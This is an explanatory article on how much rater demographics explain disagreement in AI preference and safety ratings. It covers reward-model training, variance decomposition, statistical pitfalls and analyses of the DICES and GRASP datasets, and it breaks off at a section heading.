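# How much preference disagreement observed rater demographics explain

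## What rater data record and what the question asks

Developers of AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers, and they train later versions on those judgments. Raters often disagree. Some datasets also record the raters' age, gender, ethnicity and country, and sometimes their religion or politics. Researchers use these records to ask how much of the disagreement these characteristics explain and what the rest consists of.

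*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, collected people's views on how a chatbot should handle value-laden requests. One request was for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only the economics, without moral or religious comment. Others wanted it to point out the drawbacks for women or explain the Islamic context. Suppose a chatbot lists the economic advantages, cites its sources and stops, and one person scores the answer 85 out of 100 while another scores it 30. Both people are raters, meaning people who score, label or compare texts or model responses. The answer is the item, meaning the thing they judge.

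Suppose the dataset shows that the first rater is 34 and lives in Mexico, while the second is 58 and lives in Japan. This one pair can't show whether age or country explains their disagreement, because the two also differ in countless ways that nobody recorded, and either might pick a different number tomorrow. With several hundred raters, a researcher can check whether older raters or Japanese raters give such answers lower scores on average. If they do, age or country predicts part of the disagreement. The researcher still has to measure how large that part is, because Japanese raters in their fifties will also disagree with each other.

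### How judgments become a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use ratings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how much people will like the response. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score highly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe two standard ways to train a reward model. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards r of responses A and B into a probability that a rater picks A:

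P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The alternative is regression, in which raters score each response from 1 to 5 and training minimises the squared difference between the reward and the scores.

Neither method has a term for the rater. If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(60/40), about 0.41. The gap is the same whether 60 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or each of the 100 would pick A six times in ten. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context because developers pool the judgments anonymously.

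Pooling of this kind amounts to a vote, and the training method determines the voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pairwise training, given unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a response beats an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Regression converges on the average score instead. An invented example shows how much their results can differ. In it, 60% of raters want brief answers, 40% want thorough ones, and all of them score three answers to the same question.

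| Answer | Score from raters who want brevity (60%) | Score from raters who want thoroughness (40%) | Average score | Average chance of beating the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Long | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Pairwise training ranks the short answer highest, so everyone gets the majority's favourite. Regression ranks the medium answer highest, though it is nobody's first choice. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects to training for an "average user" who matches no real person. That objection applies well to the regression result, but the pairwise result fails differently, because it suits 60% of people perfectly and the others hardly at all.

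The reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained mostly did not give two responses nearly equal rewards when raters were split between them, though a reward model could in principle signal a split that way. One was a regression model trained on the aggregated labels of HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people score each response. The average gap between its two rewards was 1.57 on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, and 1.34 on pairs where raters strongly favoured opposite responses. Training on every individual vote did not solve the problem.

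### Four sources of a disagreement

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) draws on a frequently cited scheme by Aroyo and Welty, which traces disagreement to an ambiguous task, an ambiguous input or the rater's attitude. To ask how much demographics explain, we can group task and input together as ambiguity, but we need to divide the rater's contribution into factors the dataset records, factors it omits, and inconsistency, which gives four sources in total.

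An observed covariate is any characteristic of a rater that the dataset records. Demographics are the covariates that describe social position, such as age, gender, ethnicity, country, education and religion. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, treat demographics as proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly. How well a proxy works depends on the item being rated. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss and could receive either a religious or a secular reply. A rater's religion would plausibly predict which reply they prefer, but age would predict it only to the extent that belief varies with age among the raters.

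Raters can differ in stable ways that the data don't record, which statisticians call unobserved heterogeneity. For example, two equally devout raters may disagree about the reply to the grieving user because one finds it comforting when a chatbot invokes faith and the other finds it presumptuous, and each would make the same choice next month. How much heterogeneity is unobserved depends partly on the questionnaire. If it covers only age, gender and ethnicity, differences in religion are unobserved, but adding a question about religion would record them. A low figure for "demographics" therefore applies only to the characteristics that the questionnaire covered.

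**Ambiguity in the item or the task.** Raters with identical tastes can disagree because they are answering different questions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates cases where the instructions do not settle the right label from cases where the item lacks information that a rater needs. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* has an example of each. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", a rater may label Berlin as a place or as an organisation unless the guidelines specify which. Whether a text with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the text may not reveal. Chatbot prompts can be ambiguous too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found raters split over two responses that each fairly interpreted a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One described itself in the voice of a server, and the other imitated the program's command prompt and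 waited for input.

One person's ratings can be inconsistent because raters tire, misread, click carelessly, or have no firm view. Siththaranjan and colleagues model this as a stable liking for each response plus a new random error in each judgment. Two raters with the same likings will therefore sometimes disagree, most often when the responses are close in quality. The rating format can also contribute. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) concede that their sliding scale, which captures how strongly people feel, adds some noise within each person because it is harder to use than a simple choice.

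These sources of disagreement overlap. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) distinguish systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, and note that different groups can read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways. A reclaimed slur is probably an example. A rater who hears the word used affectionately among friends may assume the author is friendly, while one who has only met it as an insult assumes the author is hostile. Their disagreement comes from both the text's ambiguity and the raters' backgrounds, so attributing it to only one is the analyst's choice.

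### Latent types

The raters who want brevity and those who want thoroughness are latent types, which are groups of people with similar preferences. No questionnaire recorded these groups, so a researcher has to infer them from raters' choices. Raters could realistically disagree over length. In one pair that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53.

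In a hypothetical study, 1,000 raters judge that pair, and half of them are under 40. In each age group, half the raters want brief answers, half want thorough ones, and all choose accordingly. The short response then wins 50% of the votes in both groups, so age explains none of the disagreement, which is due entirely to rater type. If instead 60% of the younger raters and 40% of the older ones want brevity, the groups differ by 20 percentage points, which a study of this size would easily detect. Yet guessing each rater's choice from age alone would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

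Detecting types of rater takes more than one vote per person. The necklace question could have split evenly even if all 1,000 raters had flipped coins. But if a rater picks the shorter response in 18 of 20 comparisons on unrelated subjects, a preference for brevity is a better explanation than chance. Types are also a simplification, since the desire for detail surely varies by degree. Gârbacea notes that the same user may also want different responses when browsing idly and when facing a serious decision. If the dataset doesn't record the situation, this reasonable change will look like inconsistency.

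### What turns on the answer

Developers who worry that their raters are unrepresentative can balance the pool by recruiting equal numbers from each group or matching the census. This corrects for differences between the groups they recruit by. It has no effect on a latent type that is equally common in every group, but no correction is needed there, because any mix of the groups will contain the type in the right proportion. Problems arise when raters and users differ in a characteristic that nobody balanced. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions and whose customers are mostly well-off. Feedback from these customers trains the chatbot to say less about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A pool perfectly balanced by age and gender could have the same fault. The example also shows that a characteristic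 may account for little of the total disagreement, because few raters have it, and still matter greatly to the people who do.

Balancing changes how much weight each group has in the reward model, but the model still pools the groups and returns one score for everyone.

The other practical question is whether group labels can stand in for data on individuals. Asking new users for their age and country takes much less effort than collecting dozens of ratings from each of them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports on the survey of about 1,000 people behind *CoVal*, acknowledges that no single default behaviour will satisfy everyone on some disagreements, and raises the possibility of several defaults. Defaults by country or age would make sense if people within a country or an age group mostly agreed. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something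 about a person from their group's average. In the example with 60% and 40%, a chatbot that set the length of its answers by age would choose the wrong length for four users in ten, compared with five in ten if it used one length for everybody.

### The main datasets

Which of the sources a researcher can separate depends on who rated what. Disagreement over an item shows up only when several people judge the same item. A stable taste shows up only when each person judges many items, and inconsistency is easiest to measure when the same person judges the same item twice. The datasets that recur in this literature differ on all of these points:

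- DICES holds safety ratings of chatbot conversations by rater pools that its makers recruited for demographic diversity, with dozens of ratings or more for every conversation.
- PRISM links the scores that 1,500 people gave to chatbot responses, in conversations on topics of their own choosing, to a detailed questionnaire on their background and values.
- HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) present in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, has 23,404 people in the US and the UK, recruited by age, ethnicity and politics, compare pairs of anonymous chatbots.
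- Community Alignment, the dataset of Zhang, Milli and colleagues, contains choices among four responses by 3,603 raters in five countries, with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts.
- OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, consists of questions from US public-opinion surveys together with the answers of demographic groups, and so records opinions on public issues instead of ratings of chatbot responses.

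Even ideal raters can only express preferences among the responses they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models, and in 60 to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or values centred on economic and physical security. A rater who would have preferred such a response could not show it, so the data could not record a disagreement that might have followed religion or country.

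## How to measure the share of disagreement that demographics explain

Suppose every rater in a dataset scores every chatbot response. To find out how much of their disagreement demographics explain, a researcher can treat each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item effect + leniency + taste + noise

The overall mean is the average of all the scores. An item effect is the difference between one response's average score and the overall mean. Leniency is the difference between one rater's average score and the overall mean, so it measures a tendency to score everything high or low. Taste is a rater's stable preference for some responses over others, beyond what leniency and the item effects explain. Noise is the part of a score that would change if the same rater scored the same response again.

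Say the overall mean is 3.7 on a five-point scale. A rater with a leniency of +0.5 scores a response with an item effect of +0.3, so we'd expect a 4.5. If she rated it many times and her scores would average 2.5, her taste for it is −2.0. If she gives it a 3 today, the noise is +0.5.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum for the labels that train machine-learning models. In place of taste, it has stable differences in how raters interpret an item, because we can't tell from scores alone whether a rater dislikes a response or has read it differently. It also has a separate term for ambiguity. In the sum above, ambiguity adds to taste when each rater settles on one reading, and to noise when raters waver. In one of the paper's examples, the same person might label the remark "Oh, that's just perfect" offensive on one occasion and harmless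 on another.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out the values of each part are. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. The invented figures below add up to 1.00.

| Part of the score | Variance | Variance that demographics explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item effect | 0.30 | none |
| Leniency | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Taste | 0.20 | 0.02 |
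| Noise | 0.30 | none |

Demographics can explain disagreement only through leniency and taste. If older raters score everything lower, age explains part of the variation in leniency. If religious raters give higher scores to replies that mention faith, religion explains part of the variation in taste. Demographics can't explain item effects, which are the same for every rater, or noise, which nothing recorded about a rater can predict.

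### What to divide by

The explained share is the fraction of a stated variance that covariates account for. In the example, demographics account for a variance of 0.06, but the share depends on which of three defensible denominators we use.

Dividing by the total variance, as most regressions do, gives 6%. The total includes item effects, which reflect agreement that some responses are better than others, so the share depends on which items the researcher picked. If a wider mix of good and bad responses doubled the item variance to 0.60, the share would fall to 4.6% even with the same raters. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* similarly reports more shared variance when the photographed faces were more diverse, and also when people answered yes or no instead of using a multi-point scale.

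Removing item effects leaves a variance of 0.70, of which demographics explain 8.6%. This remaining variance is closest to the ordinary meaning of disagreement. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) measures disagreement over an item as the variance of its scores across raters, and in the example that variance averages 0.70 over the items.

Removing noise as well leaves only the stable differences between raters, 0.20 of leniency and 0.20 of taste. Demographics explain 15% of these differences. This figure is the relevant one for asking whether lasting differences between people follow social position, but it is the hardest to estimate.

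### Leniency cancels in comparisons

Now let one rater compare responses A and B, and assume she picks whichever she would score higher at that moment. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

(item effect of A − item effect of B) + (taste for A − taste for B) + (noise on A − noise on B)

Comparing a rater's two scores removes the effect of her leniency, because it raises or lowers both equally. *A simple model of choice* (2019), a tutorial on the statistics of choosing, gives an example with two goods whose average utilities are 1 and 3. If each utility varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, a person chooses the second good 92% of the time. Adding the same constant to both utilities doesn't change that percentage.

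The item effects are the same for all raters, so they don't contribute to disagreement over this pair. If taste and noise are independent across the two responses, their variances double, to 0.40 and 0.60. The taste variance that demographics explain also doubles, from 0.02 to 0.04. Demographics therefore explain 10% of the variance in stable taste in the comparison, and 4% of the variance in taste and noise combined. The corresponding shares for scores were 15% and 8.6%.

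Independence is a strong assumption. If A and B are both long, a rater's dislike of length also mostly cancels. If both replies to a grieving user mention faith, religion can explain less of the disagreement than if only one does. A recorded choice also contains less information than the difference in scores, since it shows only which response scored higher. If a pair splits raters evenly and every part is normally distributed, the 4% becomes about 2.5% of the variance in choices.

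This matters because developers often train reward models on comparisons, while much of the evidence about demographics comes from ratings. With the 0.06 held fixed, demographics always explain 8.6% of the disagreement in scores. In comparisons, they explain none of the disagreement if the 0.06 is all leniency, and 12% if it is all taste, because the 0.06 doubles to 0.12 out of a total of 1.00. An estimate from ratings can therefore be too high or too low when applied to preferences.

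Many regressions can't show which case applies. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted regressions to ten datasets of labelled text and found that the recorded characteristics accounted for at most about a tenth of the total variance. Their regression gives each text its own average level and each characteristic one coefficient that applies to every text. It can therefore capture a tendency of older raters to give higher scores in general, but not a tendency to score some texts higher and others lower. Applied to the example, it would attribute 4% of the total variance to demographics and miss the 0.02 of taste. All of that 4% would be leniency, which disappears in a comparison.

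Measuring the taste part requires interaction terms, which let the effect of an item's features depend on who is rating. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) included such terms for harmful language. In one set of Reddit comments, hateful words raised offensiveness ratings more for older raters. Such differences would also affect how raters compare a comment with hateful words to one without. But interaction terms cover only measured features, so they are likely to underestimate the share of taste that demographics explain.

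With comparison data, any group effect must reflect taste. In their main analysis, Petrova and colleagues model a person's preference as the sum of a baseline and separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics. This model can't represent a preference found only among, say, young conservatives. They checked for such combinations separately by looking at how often different groups declared a tie.

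### Telling taste from noise

With one score per rater and item, a researcher can't separate taste from noise. They can estimate the item variance from the items' averages and the leniency variance from the raters' averages, but the remaining variance of 0.50 could be nearly all taste or nearly all noise. They therefore can't calculate the 15%. Demographics could explain anywhere from 8.6% of the stable differences, if the whole 0.50 were taste, to 27%, if taste were only the 0.02 that demographics predict.

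Asking each rater for the same judgment twice separates noise from taste. Item effect, leniency and taste are the same both times, so any difference between the two scores is noise, and half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 photographs of men's faces twice, a week apart. About half of the women rated by their own taste, and the variance in their scores divided as follows.

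| Share of the total variance | Paintings | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item effect | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Small session effects make up the rest. Without the second session, taste and noise for the paintings would have been a single combined share of about 69%, and a sceptic could have attributed all of it to carelessness.

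The participants were all women aged 19 to 33, and most were psychology undergraduates in Vienna. Gender could explain none of the 46.5%, and age and education varied too little to explain much of it. So stable differences in taste can be large among people whose demographics barely differ, at least for abstract art.

Leder and colleagues also had to decide whether to count leniency as taste, since a generous rater may like everything more or may just use the top of the scale. Private taste makes up 74% of the stable variance for paintings and 36% for faces if leniency is left out, and 79% and 44% if it is counted. The choice mattered more in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, where private taste made up 59% to 75% of the stable variance without leniency, depending on the style of voice, and 80% to 90% with it.

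Repeat ratings also give the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given how often raters contradict themselves. In the worked example, someone who knew every item effect and every rater's leniency and tastes could explain only 70% of the variance. Item effects and demographics together explain 36%, about half of that ceiling. For disagreement over the pair of responses, the ceiling is 40% and demographics explain 4%, a tenth of what any predictor could explain.

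*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* applies the same idea to agreement, treating raters' correlation with their own earlier answers as an upper bound on their agreement with each other. When people judged whether unfamiliar faces looked male or female, the two correlations were close, at 0.87 with themselves and 0.79 with other people. For how dominant a face looked, they were 0.62 and 0.37. Correlating scores across items removes differences in leniency, so the invented variances in the worked example would give correlations of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 for raters with themselves and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 with each other. The example is therefore about as noisy and as divided as real judgments of dominance. There are separate measurements of how consistently people rate text and chatbot responses.

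Datasets of AI outputs seldom include repeat ratings, so researchers often separate taste from noise by assuming that ratings have some structure. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes one such method, matrix factorisation, which gives each item a position on a few hidden dimensions and each rater a weight on each dimension. If one dimension is length, a rater who consistently marks long responses down gets a negative weight on it, and the method predicts that she will dislike long responses she hasn't seen. The method counts whatever fits the dimensions as taste and everything else as noise, including a rater's stable dislike of one response that is unrelated to her other dislikes.

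In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight language models summarise 290 Bangla sentences in emojis and three fluent speakers rate every summary once. Because each speaker rated eight summaries of the same sentence, Sadab and Sakhawat could separate out a speaker's tendency to rate all the summaries of that sentence high or low, which made up 22.9% of the variance. A speaker's general leniency made up 29.1% and the residual 32.6%. The residual mixes noise with any stable liking for a particular string of emojis. With three raters these percentages are rough, but they suggest that leniency, which comparisons would remove, can be a large part of the variation in how people rate AI outputs.

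### R-squared rises by chance

In a regression, the explained share is R-squared, the fraction of the variance in scores that the fitted predictions account for. Adding a covariate can't lower R-squared on the data used for the fit, because setting the new covariate's coefficient to zero would leave the fit unchanged. In real data, even an irrelevant covariate almost always correlates slightly with the scores by chance, so adding it raises R-squared.

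The rise can be large when raters are few. With 100 raters and 20 columns of demographic answers unrelated to their scores, the columns will on average "explain" 20/99, or about 20%, of the variance in the raters' average scores. If each rater scores 50 responses and the variances are those of the worked example, that is about 4% of the total variance, as much as the real effect of demographics on leniency in the example. The usual correction, adjusted R-squared, would remove only less than half a percentage point of this if it counted all 5,000 scores as separate observations.

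A better check is to fit the regression on some raters and predict the scores of others, since accidental correlations won't recur in new people. Another is to shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters and refit, to see what R-squared arises by chance. Both checks matter more as researchers add combinations of characteristics, because five age bands, two genders and five ethnic groups already make 50 combinations.

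### Significance is not size

Papers often report that a group difference is statistically significant, meaning that a gap this large would seldom arise if the groups were really alike. Suppose two groups of 100 raters score the same response, and their averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors wide and passes the conventional threshold of 1.96. (A study that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size would need about 175 raters in each group.)

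However, each group's average lies only 0.15 standard deviations from the joint average. The variance between groups is therefore 0.15², or 0.0225, and the variance within each group is 1, so group membership explains 0.0225/1.0225, or 2.2%, of the variance in scores for that response. If we draw one rater at random from each group, the rater from the higher-scoring group will give the higher score about 58% of the time. With 10,000 raters in each group, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations between the group averages would be just as statistically significant but would explain only 0.02% of the variance.

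Significance also depends on what the analysis counts as an independent observation. If 100 raters in each group each score 50 responses, there are 5,000 scores per group but only 100 people whose leniency could differ by chance. With the variances of the worked example, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.065. Treating the scores as independent once item effects are removed gives 0.017, which overstates the precision almost fourfold. Giving each rater their own intercept in the regression corrects this, and some published demographic effects may no longer be significant after the correction.

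Sadab and Sakhawat tested whether eight language models differed in quality, and the result depended on how the analysis treated the three raters. The differences between models had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ when tested against the residual, but 0.76 when the raters were treated as a sample from a larger population. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 raters would have made the ranking reliable, but that with three raters, no number of extra sentences could have done so. The same reasoning applies to demographic groups, because a dataset with a million ratings may contain only a few dozen people from the group of interest.

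In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measure how much the members of a group agree with each other and divide that by how much they agree with everyone else. They call this ratio the group association index. A value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. To account for the dependence among each person's ratings, they keep those ratings together while randomly reassigning the demographic profiles among the raters many times, then count how often the index is at least as extreme as in the real data.

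This is a sound test of whether a group has a distinct perspective, but the index doesn't measure the share of disagreement that demographics explain. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a group that scores 0.20 internally and 0.16 with outsiders has an index of 1.25, which could easily be significant in a large panel. Yet the group's low internal score means that its members still disagree with each other a great deal.

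### When a small share matters

In the necklace example, 60% of the raters under 40 preferred the short response, against 40% of an equal number of older raters. If a choice of the short response counts as 1 and a choice of the long one as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the variance of the choices is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Age therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance in choices.

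Yet most younger raters prefer the short response and most older raters prefer the long one. A reward model trained only on the younger raters would score the short response higher, and one trained only on the older raters would score the long one higher by the same margin. The share looks small partly because the calculation squares the gap between groups. If 70% of younger raters and 30% of older raters prefer the short response, the share is 16%. At 80% and 20%, which most people would call a stark divide, it is still only 36%.

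The share also shrinks when few raters have the characteristic, as in the Pell Grant example. Suppose 5% of raters belong to a religious minority, and 90% of them reject a response that splits the other raters evenly. Membership then explains 3% of the variance in choices. That is less than age explains in the necklace example, even though the minority is much closer to unanimous than either age group.

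## Safety ratings by demographically balanced panels

Most rating datasets collect three to five judgments per item, so a group that makes up a fifth of the raters contributes only about one. Aroyo and colleagues avoided this problem in DICES by collecting at least 60 safety ratings for every chatbot conversation.

### The conversations and the questions

The conversations, none longer than five turns, come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer. Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from it.

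| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 | 123 |
| Raters kept after quality checks | 160 | 104 |
| Country | India and US | US |
| Balanced by | country and gender | ethnicity, age and gender |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

In DICES-350 every rater judged every conversation, so groups can't differ merely because they saw different material. Aroyo and colleagues planned for ten raters in each of the 12 combinations of three age bands and four ethnic groups. They then dropped 19 people for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 57 women and 47 men. Of these 104 raters, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

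Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each safety question. In DICES-350, eight questions are about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political affiliation, and two about policy breaches such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" makes the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of overall verdicts are "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

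This rule magnifies small differences in leniency. Suppose one rater has a 1% chance of answering "yes" to each question and another has a 3% chance. If their answers are independent, the first will call 15% of conversations unsafe and the second 39%. The rule also hides some disagreement, since two raters who both say "unsafe" may object to different things.

### What a hundred verdicts per conversation add

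*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters.

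If five raters were drawn at random from the whole panel, a majority would call the conversation unsafe about 66% of the time. The figure would be about 25% with five White raters and about 83% with five Black raters. A dataset with the usual number of raters could therefore record either label, and nobody could tell afterwards whether ethnicity, chance or an ambiguous item was responsible.

Yet even on this conversation, ethnicity explains only 11% of the variance in the Black and White raters' verdicts, if "unsafe" counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The gap may also be due to chance. It is about 2.5 standard errors, and among 350 conversations, four or five would show a gap of that size by chance alone. Researchers have to pool the conversations to find out whether groups differ systematically.

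### Agreement inside and outside a group

Prabhakaran and colleagues did this with GRASP. For DICES-350, they calculated and tested its group association index as follows:

1. Take every pair of raters within a group and find how often they give different verdicts on the same conversation. Divide this by the rate that random verdicts would produce, and subtract the result from 1. This is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.
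2. Do the same for pairs that combine one member of the group with one outsider.
3. Divide the first figure by the second to get the index.
4. Recalculate all three figures after each of many random shuffles of the raters' profiles. A result is significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a more extreme value in the same direction.

Two verdicts drawn at random from all of DICES-350 would differ a little over half the time. The panel's typical alpha is about 0.17, so two raters judging the same conversation still differ roughly 43% of the time.

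| Group | Raters | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.215* | 0.189* | 1.14* |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.92 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159* | 0.91 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073* | 0.134* | 0.54* |
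| Black women | 16 | 0.213* | 0.188 | 1.13* |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238* | 0.199** | 1.20* |
| White men | 9 | 0.218* | 0.173 | 1.26** |
| White women | 16 | 0.114* | 0.152* | 0.75* |

One asterisk marks a result that is significant on its own, and two mark a result that remains significant after a correction for the number of tests. Latine raters as a whole, Latine women, Black women and White men agree internally more than chance would predict, while Asian women and White women agree less. None of these six results remains significant after the correction. The three age groups have indices between 0.97 and 1.05, none of them significant.

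The test is one-sided, in whichever direction a value falls, so we'd expect about one group in ten to pass it by chance, or about two of the 20 groups that Prabhakaran and colleagues tested. They found six significant indices, but only the one for White men remains significant after the correction. Group membership is probably related to agreement for some groups in this panel, but the evidence for any particular group is weak.

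The effect looks even smaller when averaged across groups. Weighted by size, the five ethnic groups have an average agreement (alpha) of 0.171 among their own members and 0.173 with outsiders. The averages are the same for the ten combinations of ethnicity and gender. Groups whose members agree unusually little offset the cohesive ones. The comparison is rough because each alpha has its own baseline for chance, but it suggests that two raters who share an ethnicity and a gender typically agree no more than two who don't.

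A group can also have an index above 1 without having a distinct perspective, because raters who stay close to the panel's general view will agree well with outsiders and even better with each other. If this were all that set Latine women apart, squaring their agreement with outsiders and dividing by the panel's average of 0.172 would predict their internal agreement. The result is 0.23, close to the actual 0.238. For White men the same calculation gives 0.17, well below their actual 0.218, so they are the best candidates for a viewpoint of their own. Their cohesion looks like shared leniency. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute it to how often White men say "safe", which is nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with less than twice as often in the whole panel.

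Disagreement within groups remains large on every measure in the study. On an average conversation, about 16% of White men disagree with their group's most common rating. For whole ethnic groups, the figure ranges from 26% among White raters to 34% among multiracial raters.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that developers decide how to diversify a panel by looking for the group with the highest index. In DICES-350, this method favours ethnicity combined with gender (1.26) over ethnicity alone (1.14), gender (1.07) or age (1.05). However, the highest of ten indices from small groups will tend to exceed the highest of three from larger groups by chance alone.

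### Which groups call more conversations unsafe

Groups can differ in their average verdicts even when members of the same group disagree with each other. To study the averages, Homan and colleagues combined both DICES samples, for a total of 101,286 verdicts by 252 raters. Their multilevel model includes a level of perceived risk for each conversation, an intercept for each rater's leniency, and terms for ethnicity, gender, age, education and the round of data collection.

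| Comparison | Reported effect (95% interval) | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Asian vs White | 3.08 (2.17–4.39) | 1.12 |
| Indigenous vs White | 2.27 (1.24–4.23) | 0.82 |
| Latine vs White | 1.28 (0.89–1.86) | 0.25 |
| Black vs White | 1.14 (0.78–1.70) | 0.13 |
| East Asian vs White | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | −0.64 |
| Women vs men | 1.25 (0.98–1.59) | 0.22 |
| Increasing age (linear trend) | 0.67 (0.61–0.74) | −0.41 |

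An effect above 1 means that a group is more likely to call conversations unsafe. Homan and colleagues call these figures odds ratios, but the model they describe is a probit model, so the term isn't strictly correct. The logarithm of each figure is the model's coefficient, on a scale where the random variation in individual verdicts has a standard deviation of 1.

Compared with White raters, South Asian and Indigenous raters flagged more and East Asian raters flagged less. Older raters flagged less than younger ones. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result for age, but the coefficients and the discussion both support this one.) The South Asian result may partly reflect country, because more than half of the raters recruited for DICES-990 lived in India and the model has no term for where a rater lives.

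Age has the clearest effect here, yet the age groups in GRASP were not especially cohesive. These findings can both hold if younger raters are somewhat stricter on average than older raters but vary widely among themselves. Two younger raters would then disagree about as often as a younger and an older rater. The data also differ, since GRASP used only the US panel.

After the model accounts for demographics, rater intercepts still have a standard deviation of 0.90. (The published table must give exponentials here too, because one of its correlations exceeds 1.) Two raters with identical recorded characteristics would differ in leniency by about 1.0 on average, compared with a gap of 0.22 between women and men. Only the South Asian coefficient is as large as this average difference between individuals.

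### How much of the leniency demographics explain

The published figures lead to two conflicting estimates, one of which is that demographics explain about a third of the variance in leniency. Weighted by the number of raters in each group, the coefficients imply a variance of roughly 0.4 between demographic groups, while the intercepts have a variance of 0.8 within them.

If demographics explained about a third of the variance in leniency, the standard deviation across raters should be about 1.1 in a model that ignores demographics. Homan and colleagues report 0.85 for that model, 0.90 after adding demographics, and 0.81 after adding combinations of them. This comparison suggests that demographics explain less than a tenth of the variance, and perhaps none. Part of the discrepancy may come from the 44 raters who did not report their ethnicity, because a model that includes ethnicity would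 normally leave them out. That seems unlikely to account for all of it, so the share demographics explain could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third.

The paper also reports a marginal R-squared of 0.28 for the demographic model. This figure includes the effect of the data-collection round and seems to leave the remaining variance between raters and between conversations out of the denominator, so it doesn't measure the share of disagreement that demographics explain. Including that variance would reduce the demographic part to about 13% of the total, even with the coefficients taken at face value.

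### Whether intersections say more

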